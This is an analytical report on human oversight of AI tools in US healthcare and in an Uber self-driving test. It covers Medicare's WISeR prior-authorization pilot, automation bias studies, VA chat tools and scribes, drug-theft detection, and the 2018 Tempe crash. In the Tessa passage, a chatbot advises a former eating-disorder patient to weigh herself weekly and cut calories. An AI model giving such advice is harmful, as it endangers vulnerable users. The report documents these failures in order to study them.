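Figures from Texas give a rare hint of what the human reviewers do. According to officials cited in EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), WISeR approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review. If both percentages refer to the same requests, reviewers approved 22 of every 38 that had not passed at first, or 58%, so they were not simply confirming the software's decisions. However, the complaint takes these figures from a newspaper report, and some of the later approvals may have followed new documents from the doctor. The figures also don't show how many of the 16% of requests that remained unapproved should have been approved.

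Some denials contained errors that a careful reading of the file would probably have caught. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told CBS News that he had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, yet the denial of the patient's spinal procedure cited numbness as the reason. A doctor in Arizona recalled a denial about the middle of the back for a patient who needed an injection in the neck. Doctors suspect that AI garbled the records in cases like these. Friese said he had not heard of any such errors.

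The doctors may be right about the cause, though a hurried person can also miss the "no" in "no numbness". For oversight, it matters more that somebody signed the denial. Either the software made the mistake and a clinician failed to catch it, or the clinician introduced it during the review. In both cases, rechecking the patient's records should have been enough to correct it.

Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington state, had severe back pain and could not walk at the beginning of 2026. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* reports that he waited three weeks for a decision on a steroid injection, was denied, and then waited another four weeks for an approval. Washington hospitals have told their trade association that denials are often inconsistent with clinical criteria, and Sen. Cantwell's office included this complaint in a report on the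 programme. Hospitals are not neutral, because they lose income from denials, but they do have the patients' records.

### What would show that AI swayed the reviewers

CMS maintains that licensed clinicians make every recommendation against payment, using standard, evidence-based procedures, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026). But TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that EFF argues AI recommendations often influence the people who review them, and that reviewers need enough time and the authority to disagree.

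The evidence so far doesn't establish that this happened in WISeR. Delays, high denial rates and even obvious mistakes could occur with reviewers who never saw an AI recommendation. A direct test would give the same requests to two groups of reviewers, one with the software's output and one without, and compare both groups' decisions with those of an independent panel. Even without such a test, it would help to know how often reviewers disagree with the software and how often later reviews reverse their denials.

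A June letter from Rep. DelBene's office (2026) asked how often doctors appeal denials and win, and what share of denied requests end in a paid claim. Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* quotes lawmakers complaining that CMS had "not yet released comprehensive data" on the pilot. The lawmakers also asked when CMS would share the findings of its first audit.

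### Automation bias in experiments

Researchers can answer part of this question with experiments in which they know the correct answers and choose which advice will be wrong. They can then measure how far people follow the bad advice.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a standard category for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists thought an AI system was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust them. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

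When the software's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was right only 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced group 24.8%, and the most experienced group 45.5%. Correct suggestions may have improved accuracy, so the gap isn't necessarily all harm from wrong ones. Even so, a hospital that relied on a senior radiologist to catch the software's mistakes would have missed more than half of them.

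*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether people spot bad advice more easily when the software explains itself. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI, and predictions from a sound AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

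The researchers also made biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from the unaided level. Some participants also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray behind the prediction, which could in principle have alerted them to a faulty model. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was small enough to be due to chance.

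Training might help where explanations do not, but in one small trial, trained physicians still did worse when a language model gave them wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have reduced the problem.

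These findings apply only partly to insurance review. None of the three experiments involved people who decide on payment, and the participants were not dealing with real patients. The researchers also made wrong advice common to measure its effect. In daily use it would probably be rarer, and a reviewer who has seen the software be right for weeks has less reason to look closely, just as a safety operator in a self-driving test vehicle may stop watching the road.

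WISeR differs in that its software, by the companies' account, never recommends a denial. But reviewers see only the requests it did not approve, and they presumably know this, so a request could look doubtful to them simply because it reached them. This effect might be weaker than that of an explicit "deny", or it might not exist. Much would depend on what reviewers see on the screen. A list of rules the software has flagged as unmet would be close to a recommendation, while the unmarked medical record would leave reviewers to form their own view.

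A reviewer also needs time to form a view. KFF Health News cites a 2023 ProPublica investigation that found doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each payment request over two months, which is too little time to study a medical file. Cigna answered that the process used simple software rather than AI, sped up payment for common, low-cost tests and treatments, and had nothing to do with prior authorization. The case shows that a process can include a doctor's decision on every request and leave almost no time for judgement, though given Cigna's account it is not an example of automation bias.

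Some states have tried to require human judgement by law. Arizona now requires an insurer's medical director to use independent medical judgement and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, according to Crowell & Moring. To enforce such a rule, an inspector would need to know which records the director opened and for how long, because the signature on a denial looks the same whether or not the director exercised independent judgement.

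### An example with fifty wrong denials

Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests, and its software approves 800 and holds back 200. Of those 200, 150 fail Medicare's rules and 50 meet them. Without a reviewer, the company would wrongly deny those 50 patients.

A clinician reviews all 200 requests. She upholds the 150 correct denials and overturns 60% of the 50 wrong ones, so 30 patients get their approval and 20 don't. Now suppose that a backlog leaves her less time for each file, and she comes to trust the software more. If she overturns only 20% of the wrong denials, 10 patients get their approval and the number who don't doubles to 40.

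| | Overturns 60% | Overturns 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials corrected | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong denials that remain | 20 | 40 |
| Correct denials | 150 | 150 |
| All denials | 170 | 190 |
| Share of denials that are wrong | 12% | 21% |

CMS would have trouble noticing the change. A clinician reviews every denial in both cases, so the company complies fully with the rule. The denial rate rises only from 17% to 19%, which could easily be normal fluctuation, and turnaround times would probably improve because the clinician is working faster. An auditor who reread 100 denials against the patients' records would find about 12 wrong ones in the first case and 21 in the second, a difference large enough to prompt questions.

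CMS couldn't judge a reviewer solely by the share of wrong denials she overturns, either. A reviewer who approved 60% of the held-back requests at random would also overturn about 30 of the 50 wrong denials, but she would approve about 90 treatments that don't meet the rules. CMS would also need to know how often she approves requests that don't meet the rules.

### How CMS pays the companies

A company could improve its reviews by giving clinicians more time, but whether it would gain from doing so depends on how CMS pays it. Medicare reimburses its regional contractors for the cost of reviewing claims, so they earn nothing extra from a denial. The WISeR companies receive a share of the spending their reviews avert, which CMS calculates from "requests that did not result in a paid claim", according to a CMS fact sheet quoted by GAO. EFF puts the share at up to 20%, while the newsletter HEALTH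 CARE un-covered puts it at up to 25% and reports that CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

CMS has several safeguards against this. It audits decisions, lowers the pay of companies with poor quality scores, and can remove a company that is often wrong. If a doctor or patient wins an appeal, CMS withholds or recovers the company's payment for that denial. Companies also bear the cost of reviewing every resubmission, which gives them a reason to get the first decision right. Before the launch, a CMS spokesman told KFF Health News that vendors "are prohibited from compensation arrangements tied to denial rates". That may be literally true, because pay depends on the value of the denied treatments, not the denial rate, but a company still earns more from each denial that stands.

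EFF found in the released reporting guide that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. In the invented example, if each treatment costs Medicare $1,000 and the company gets 20% of that, the careful reviewer's 170 denials bring in $34,000. The hurried reviewer's 190 denials bring in $38,000, or $34,200 after the full 10% cut. These figures leave out the discount and regional adjustments that CMS also applies. With the hurried reviewer, the company wrongly denies twice as many patients but earns slightly more, and it probably spends less on clinicians' time.

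Resubmissions can reverse this result. The companies get their percentage only after all resubmissions are complete, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*. If doctors resubmit half of the wrong denials and succeed each time, the careful company earns $32,000 and the hurried one earns $30,600 after the 10% cut. With a 5% cut, the hurried company would still earn more, at $32,300. The incentive to review carefully therefore depends heavily on how many doctors resubmit after a denial. Appeals add less pressure than they seem to, because a patient who never has the treatment has no refused claim to appeal.

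The threat of removal could outweigh all of this, since losing the contract would cost a company far more than a tenth of its payments. The arithmetic shows that CMS cannot rely on the quality scores alone to make careful review worthwhile, but nothing here proves that any company has denied care to make money.

### Fewer treatments

Use of the treatments that WISeR covers fell after its launch. In a research letter in JAMA, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0% from their earlier level and the other covered services fell by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Press reports of a fall of "about 20%" fit only the second figure; the two together imply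 a fall of roughly 16%. TechTarget reports no significant change in services that did not require approval, which makes it more likely that the approval requirement caused the drop.

According to HealthDay, Neprash said that the researchers could not yet tell whether patients had missed wasteful care or care they needed. If most of it was wasteful, WISeR is doing what CMS wanted. The study also can't separate the effect of AI from that of prior authorization, which reduces treatment even when people do all the reviewing. Some patients may have missed care because a request was denied or delayed, and others because their doctor never made one. According to Hanson, sixteen Washington hospitals surveyed in April reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two.

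Avoiding a treatment does not always save money. A doctor in New Jersey told CBS News that by the time a back procedure was approved, one of her patients had already gone to hospital for more expensive care. An Oklahoma cattle farmer who already drives two and a half hours for his injections was thinking of going to Kansas, where he would not need approval.

The pilot continues for now. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to end it. A House committee had approved a ban on federal money for the programme in June, but that bill stalled. Congress instead passed a stopgap spending law, which expires on 11 December 2026 and leaves WISeR running. CMS still plans to expand the programme. A 2025 planning document lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the possible additions, according to EFF. Reviewers would have to decide some of those requests urgently,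 which would leave less time to catch an error and for the patient to recover from it.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

Similar accusations against a private insurer have reached court. UnitedHealth, the largest provider of Medicare Advantage plans, has used software called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* summarises the allegation, made by families in a 2023 class action, that the company let these predictions override doctors' recommendations and denied care to which patients were entitled. The families also alleged that the company disciplined employees who departed from the predictions. If so, those employees lacked the authority a reviewer needs, however carefully they read the files. UnitedHealth denies that it uses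 nH Predict to make coverage decisions and says the tool only helps to plan care.

The plaintiffs alleged an error rate of 90%, the best-known number in the case. They based it on the share of denials that were reversed when patients appealed, but they also estimated that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At that rate, 1,000 denials would lead to about two appeals, and the other 998 would remain unexamined. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. But with so few appeals, UnitedHealth could not use the absence of complaints as evidence that its decisions were right.

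A federal judge ruled in February 2025 that the suit could go ahead on claims of breach of contract and bad faith, and dismissed most of the other claims. The ruling concerned whether the plaintiffs had a case to argue, and the judge made no finding that nH Predict was inaccurate or had replaced human judgement. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a Senate subcommittee staff report on insurers' denials of care after a hospital stay, found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for such care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. This increase doesn't show how many of the added denials were wrong, or whether the people who signed them would have decided differently without the software.

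## What happens when nobody records or follows up AI errors in healthcare?

An error that gets past a reviewer can still help prevent the next one if people record it and act on the record. Without records, a hospital can't tell a rare slip from a fault that recurs every week, and it may mistake a lack of reports for a lack of errors. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lacked such records after it gave its medical staff two AI chat tools, and its inspectors found no way to tell whether the tools had ever contributed to a mistake in a patient's care.

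### The chat tools at Veterans Affairs

VA runs the largest health system in the United States. Its staff can use two general-purpose chat tools with patients' information: VA GPT, which the department built itself, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A doctor pastes clinical information into the tool with a prompt such as "summarise this patient's last five visits", and can copy the answer into the medical record. VA has put both tools into general use, so neither is a pilot.

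The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026) examined how staff used the tools in medical work. VA had no way to measure this use, so the inspectors looked at an application where staff shared their prompts. Of the 135 prompts in it, 79 were clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summaries and six for other purposes.

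These numbers show what staff wanted to use the tools for, but not how often they did. Staff might have run one shared prompt thousands of times and never run another. The inspectors sorted the prompts by purpose but reported no test of the answers, so nobody has published an error rate for VA's chat tools.

The inspectors cited error rates from outside research by Asgari and colleagues. In that study, a language model fabricated 1.5% of the sentences it wrote in clinical notes. The researchers classed 44% of those fabrications as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. That is about one major fabrication per 150 sentences, so roughly one in eight 20-sentence notes would contain one, or fewer if the errors cluster in the same notes. The model also omitted 3.5% of the relevant sentences, and 17% of those omissions were major. VA's tools could do better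 or worse, partly because error rates depend on the prompt.

### Why leaders compared the tools to search engines

OMB labels AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect health and safety, among other things, even if a person checks the output.

VA did not apply this label to either chat tool. If it had, it would have had to follow OMB's minimum practices, such as testing the tools before use and monitoring them afterwards. It would also have had to assess their likely effects, train users and offer patients a way to challenge decisions.

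VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that the tools were like search engines, and stressed that users were responsible for the results. Few people would blame VA for not testing a search engine if a doctor used it to look up a drug and misread the page, so the comparison gave the department a reason to leave safety to individual users. It also fit government policy, since OMB had told agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles to innovation. One leader summed up the guidance as "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level".

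The VA Office of Inspector General rejected the comparison because a search engine links to existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text, which is harder to check. A doctor who follows a link can see the source and judge it. If she reads an AI summary of a long medical record, she can't see what is missing unless she also reads the record, which the summary was meant to save her from doing. The comparison was also literally wrong, because neither tool could search the web at the time of the review. VA has since turned on web search in Copilot Chat.

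VA could have applied the label only to certain uses of the chat tool, such as writing clinical notes, and tested the prompts staff were already sharing. That would have answered the better argument for leaving the label off, which is that much of what people ask it to do, such as tidying up an email, poses no risk to patients, and that no test could cover every possible prompt. The inspectors also relied on tested prompts in their own work. They used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents with standard prompts they had evaluated, then checked the output against the originals.

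### Why nobody could trace an error

Suppose a VA doctor asks a chat tool to summarise a new patient's old records, and the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy. She copies the summary into the chart without noticing the omission. Four months later a colleague relies on it and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and the patient has a serious reaction.

The hospital would report this to the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which VA shares with the Defense Department, probably as a medication error. The form had no category for AI, and nothing in the chart showed that a chat tool had written the summary. An investigator could reasonably conclude that the first doctor had been careless. Even an investigator who suspected the chat tool could not find the other patients whose charts contained summaries from the same prompt.

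The VA Office of Inspector General searched the reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. That result would be reassuring only if staff had known when AI was involved and had been asked to report it. The AI lead at VA's National Center for Patient Safety told the inspectors that a safety manager might classify an incident by what happened to the patient and never identify the AI's role.

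The centre knew about this gap. In 2025, it asked the Defense Health Agency to add AI to the form's list of causes, but got no formal decision. It also had little contact with the officials introducing the chat tools, and its AI lead recalled only one meeting about AI with the office responsible for digital health. In January 2026, before finishing the full review, the VA Office of Inspector General issued a warning titled *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found that VA's work on AI in healthcare depended on an informal collaboration between the department's chief AI officer and the acting director of its National AI Institute, which had three staff. VA's health system had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI.

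Staff could discuss VA GPT and give feedback on a Microsoft Teams site, which had 10,997 active users over 90 days, who wrote 1,303 posts and replies. A doctor could have described a bad summary there, but a discussion site works as an error channel only if somebody has a duty to investigate the posts.

### The scribe pilot

VA took more care with its AI scribe than with its chat tools. It classed the scribe as high-impact and applied the corresponding safeguards, although federal rules exempt some pilots from them. Yet most of the clinical prompts that staff shared for the chat tools were for tasks similar to the scribe's.

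The pilot took place at about ten medical centres in late 2025, according to *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed* (2026), a sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review. In the article, Chuck Ritter of Abridge, the scribe's vendor, said that clinicians can rate or comment on each note, and that Abridge and a VA contract team use the feedback to adjust the software. A national VA team also audits a sample of notes. Clinicians review and approve every note before it enters the official record, according to *VA Doctors Can Finally Look You in the Eye* (2025).

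| | Chat tools | AI scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Local test | No central evaluation of prompts or answers | Testing before deployment |
| Reviewer | The user | The clinician, who approves each note |
| Error channel | General safety reports without an AI category | Ratings and comments on each note |
| Monitoring | No way to identify AI-written text | Audits of a sample of notes |
| Stop rule | None in the inspectors' reports | VA discontinues uses that don't comply with the rules |

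The rule for when to stop using the scribe is the weakest part of its oversight. VA told Military Times that it continuously monitors high-impact AI uses and discontinues any that it can't bring into compliance. Neither this policy nor OMB's rule sets a limit on errors. VA's public inventory of AI uses lists some that it has retired but doesn't give the reasons, so other hospitals can't tell from it whether any of those systems failed.

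The scribe's feedback loop is also hard to evaluate. Ritter said that Abridge consistently ranked first for quality, but he gave no error rate, and even the best of several scribes could make many errors. Still, feedback can be useful even when few people give it. By late June 2026, the programme was about to record its 400,000th visit. If VA's clinicians commented on 0.93% of visits, as the San Francisco physicians in Dai and colleagues' study did, they would have sent about 3,700 comments, each attached to a particular note. The programme was no longer a pilot by then. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence (AI) scribe assistance to roll out in Primary Care* (Charon, 2026) announced that VA's Providence clinics would start using the scribe in March.

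### Harm, and the department's response

Neither of the Inspector General's reports documents harm to a patient. The inspectors interviewed leaders and read policies, messages and minutes. They don't describe checking patients' charts against the AI's answers, so they were unlikely to find harm that nobody had already reported. The public record therefore doesn't establish that the chat tools failed, only that their oversight did.

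VA accepted most of the criticism. After the January warning, it gave the patient safety centre a seat on the committee that assesses AI, and the centre planned to add an AI category to the next version of the reporting form. In May, the Under Secretary for Health agreed to consider extending the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools and to train staff to report AI-related events. He agreed only in principle to define which clinical uses are allowed, but promised guidance on testing, monitoring and penalties for misuse.

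VA aims to meet all three commitments by April 2027, fifteen months after the first warning, and its plan doesn't suspend clinical use in the meantime. The new category will help only if the person filling in the form knows that AI was involved. In the invented allergy case, the colleague who prescribed amoxicillin wouldn't know. The plan includes "transparency mechanisms", which might mean labels on AI-written text, but it doesn't explain the term.

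### How performance changes after launch

Hospitals need to keep recording errors because a tool's performance can change after a good first test, for example when the mix of patients changes. Suppose an AI scribe makes a serious error in 0.5% of primary-care notes and 2% of psychiatric notes, and a tenth of the notes are psychiatric. The overall error rate is then 0.65%. If more psychiatrists start using the scribe and half of the notes become psychiatric, the rate almost doubles to 1.25%, even though the software is the same.

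Users' habits change too. Suppose doctors correct four out of five of an AI scribe's errors in the first month, when it is unfamiliar, but only three out of five a year later. Twice as many errors would then end up in patients' records. But doctors can only report the errors they notice, so the number of reports would probably fall by about a quarter. A hospital that relied on reports would think the scribe had improved.

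The software can also change, sometimes without the hospital's knowledge. A single test before purchase, such as the one Ontario gave its AI scribes, covers only the version the vendor submitted. In 2023, an unnoticed change caused problems with Tessa, the US National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot.

Researchers designed Tessa to help prevent eating disorders by leading users through a programme of replies that people had written in advance. Cass, the company that operated Tessa, later added a generative AI feature to answer questions, so Tessa could give advice that no expert had written or checked. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said the association's contract covered the change, but the association said it had not known about it.

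In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had once had an eating disorder, tried the association's chatbot, Tessa. It advised her to weigh herself every week and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. This is common dieting advice, but it can make an eating disorder worse. She described her experience online, and the association withdrew Tessa about a day later.

Tessa was a public service rather than a pilot, and it failed both because it gave dangerous advice and because the association abandoned it. Maxwell was trying it out, not seeking treatment, so her account is evidence of harmful advice but not of an injury. The association withdrew Tessa quickly once it knew about the problem, but it had needed an outsider to find it. If its staff had asked Tessa a fixed set of questions every week, including some about losing weight, they might well have seen the advice first. If a contract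 had required Cass to announce changes, they would have known when to look more closely.

### How many notes to check

A fixed set of questions can expose a large change, but to find a rare error in ordinary notes, somebody has to check a lot of them. Suppose a fraction *p* of all notes contain a serious error. A note chosen at random is free of such errors with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* notes are all free of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the checker needs the chance of seeing none to be 5%:

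(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. The number of notes is therefore about 3 divided by the error rate:

*n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

In the family practice example, one note in 200 had the wrong dose, so *p* is 0.005 and the practice needs to check about 600 notes (598 by the exact formula). At five minutes a note, checking them would take 50 hours.

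The same formula shows what a hospital can conclude when a checker finds no errors. If she finds none in 600 notes, the hospital can be fairly confident that fewer than one note in 200 contains an error. If she finds none in 20, as many as one in seven could still contain an error.

Six hundred notes are also enough only if the checker notices every error. If she notices only 80%, she needs 750. Showing that a scribe has got worse takes even more. If the error rate doubled from one in 200 to one in 100, a batch of 600 notes would contain six errors on average instead of three. But at the old rate, about one batch in twelve would contain six or more by chance, so a single bad batch doesn't prove that the rate has changed.

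VA can draw a random sample of its scribe's notes, but it couldn't sample notes written with the chat tools because it had no way to identify them. The 180,000 safety reports can't replace that sample, because the formula only works for a random sample that somebody has checked.

### The fentanyl thefts at Erlanger

Erlanger Baroness, a hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, used AI software called Sentri7 to detect staff who steal drugs. Such programs compare electronic drug cabinet records with patients' charts and flag discrepancies for employees to investigate. The software missed signs of theft for months, according to a state Board of Nursing disciplinary order described in CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it*.

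Around 30 June 2025, colleagues noticed that a nurse anaesthetist on duty was slurring his words and swaying with his eyes closed. He later admitted that since March he had been taking fentanyl, a powerful opioid, left over after operations. He used it once or twice a week at first and every day by June. The hospital audited his records and found about five occasions when the Sentri7 software had not flagged missing drugs. It also found other mismatches between the drugs dispensed and the waste recorded that the software should have flagged.

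Five is far fewer than the dozens of thefts the nurse's account implies. The records may have matched on the other days. If a nurse records leftover fentanyl as thrown away and then keeps it, the software has no discrepancy to find. Better software might have caught him sooner, but it would not necessarily have caught every theft.

The reason for the misses is still unclear. The board wrote that Sentri7 was in an "initial learning phase" at Erlanger. Kristy Drollinger, an executive at Wolters Kluwer, which sells the software, said there is no such phase because the software trains on nine to twelve months of past data when a hospital installs it. She was speaking generally, not about Erlanger. The company declined to answer questions about the case but said it was "confident in our software".

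Terri Vidals, the founder of Rxpert Solutions, suspected user error because detecting this kind of theft is a basic task for the software. Jacob Smith, who runs drug security at Johns Hopkins Medicine, said that such programs work less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and record drugs differently. If the software was still in a learning phase, hospitals would need manual checks in the first months. If the cause was user error, they would need better training, and if the software is weak in operating rooms, they would need permanent human checks there. Erlanger declined to comment, so other hospitals can't tell which of these they need.

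Some evidence suggests that the software can work. In a 2022 study, an earlier version searched two years of data from ten hospitals and found all 22 nurses the hospitals already knew had stolen drugs, between a week and a year and a half sooner than people had. The lead author worked for the company that owned the software at the time. By the same calculation as for the clinical notes, finding 22 out of 22 is still compatible with the software missing one thief in eight. The study also tested it only on nurses who had already been caught, and they may have been easier to detect than those who had not.

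Erlanger was using Sentri7 routinely, not piloting it, and by the board's account the software did not work as intended. CBS News reports no injury to a patient, although an anaesthetist who can barely stay awake puts patients in danger. Hospitals must report stolen drugs confidentially to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration, but they don't have to mention any AI software involved. The case became public only because Tennessee routinely releases its disciplinary orders.

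### What ECRI's reporting scheme can reveal

In 2026 ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, expanded its Problem Reporting Network to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI, and asked hospitals and clinicians across the United States to report them. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* explains that nobody had been centrally tracking how often wrong or misleading AI output reaches patients.

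The scheme can reveal faults that several hospitals share. One hospital may dismiss a scribe's wrong dose as a one-off, but if six hospitals report the same mistake with the same product, the vendor has something specific to fix. A report from Erlanger could have prompted other hospitals to recheck their operating-room records.

But neither reports nor doctors' complaints about WISeR can show how common an error is. Suppose ECRI receives thirty reports about one scribe and three about another. The first may be less accurate, have ten times as many users, or have users who are more willing to report errors. To tell which, ECRI would need to know how many notes each scribe had written and what share of the errors people had reported.

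A survey by ECRI suggests that many AI errors will never be reported to the organization. According to HIT Consultant's *ECRI Expands Problem Reporting Network to Track Clinical AI Errors*, ECRI asked 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance about the past year. Of these, 31% had come across an AI output they considered wrong or misleading, 9% said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care, and 35% weren't sure whether one had. These are percentages of leaders, not of AI outputs, so they don't give an error rate.

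Some people who notice an error will not report it. ECRI (2026) ranks poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth among the year's ten main patient-safety concerns, and a culture of blame eighth. Blame can discourage staff from reporting incidents of any kind (24x7), and AI scribes may make the problem worse. A doctor who reports that a scribe's error harmed a patient also has to admit that she signed the note. Reporting an error she corrected in time is easier, so ECRI may be least likely to receive reports of the most harmful errors.

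## What went wrong in industrial pilots?

The best-documented failure of an industrial AI pilot is the crash of 18 March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government, obtained the car's sensor data and video of the person who was supposed to take over in an emergency. Few industrial pilots have had an investigation like this, and there is little public information about pilots in factories, mines, power plants and warehouses.

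### Uber's test programme

Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, kept 40 test cars in Tempe, all Volvo XC90s to which Uber had added cameras, radar and lidar (laser distance sensors). The software did all the driving on routes that Uber had mapped in advance. An operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to keep both hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. The system was still in development, but this was a pilot because Uber was using it to find faults and collect data. The pilot failed because one of the cars killed someone, and Uber later gave it up.

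The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a company that had prepared its operators, but not its software, for jaywalkers. Trainees practised on a closed course with motorised dummies, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. The software could recognise pedestrians, but away from a crosswalk it didn't assume by default that they might cross. It could predict a crossing only if it kept classifying someone as a pedestrian long enough to measure their direction.

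The cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, but those drives were no substitute for deliberately walking a bicycle (or moving a dummy) across a car's path and checking what the software predicted.

### From detection to impact

The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

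| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
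| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software detects an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator turns the wheel |

The changing labels did so much damage because the software treated Herzberg as a new object each time it reclassified her, and ignored her earlier positions. With only one position, it could not measure her direction, so it predicted that she would stay still. If the label lasted for another fraction of a second, the software predicted that she would move as objects of that type usually do, which for vehicles and bicycles meant along their lane. Herzberg was walking across the lanes, so both predictions were wrong. If the software had kept her positions from the first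 two seconds, they would have shown that she was moving towards the car's lane.

### The one-second delay

Uber's engineers worried that the software would brake hard for hazards that weren't there. They therefore defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or by increasing its deceleration by more than 5 m/s² per second. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard. It didn't warn the operator during that second, although the plan was for her to take over.

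After the second was up, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

The lost second probably mattered less than the bad predictions that came before it. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was doing 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Police tests found that the car could slow at about 9 m/s² on that road. The distance a car needs to stop is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration:

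19.3² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres

Instant, full braking might therefore have stopped the car just in time. But Uber didn't allow the software to brake that hard or suddenly. Under Uber's limits, braking would have taken more than a second to build up, and by a rough calculation the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. To save her, Uber would have had to both remove the delay and relax the limits.

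By contrast, at 3.9 seconds before impact the car was 243 feet (74 metres) away. If the software had predicted her path correctly by then, the car could have stopped in time by slowing at about 2.7 m/s², far below the emergency limit.

### The safety system Uber switched off

The Volvo had a factory-installed system that could warn the driver and brake automatically. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. The Volvo's brakes also had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them.

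Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its automatic braking would have avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested a standard XC90 on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

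Uber had a sound technical reason to switch off Volvo's system, but it didn't replace all of its functions. This left the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, as the only safeguard against serious software errors.

### What the operator was doing

Video from inside the car shows that Vasquez spent 34% of her driving time, not counting stops, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her last look began about six seconds before the impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and lasted about five seconds. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

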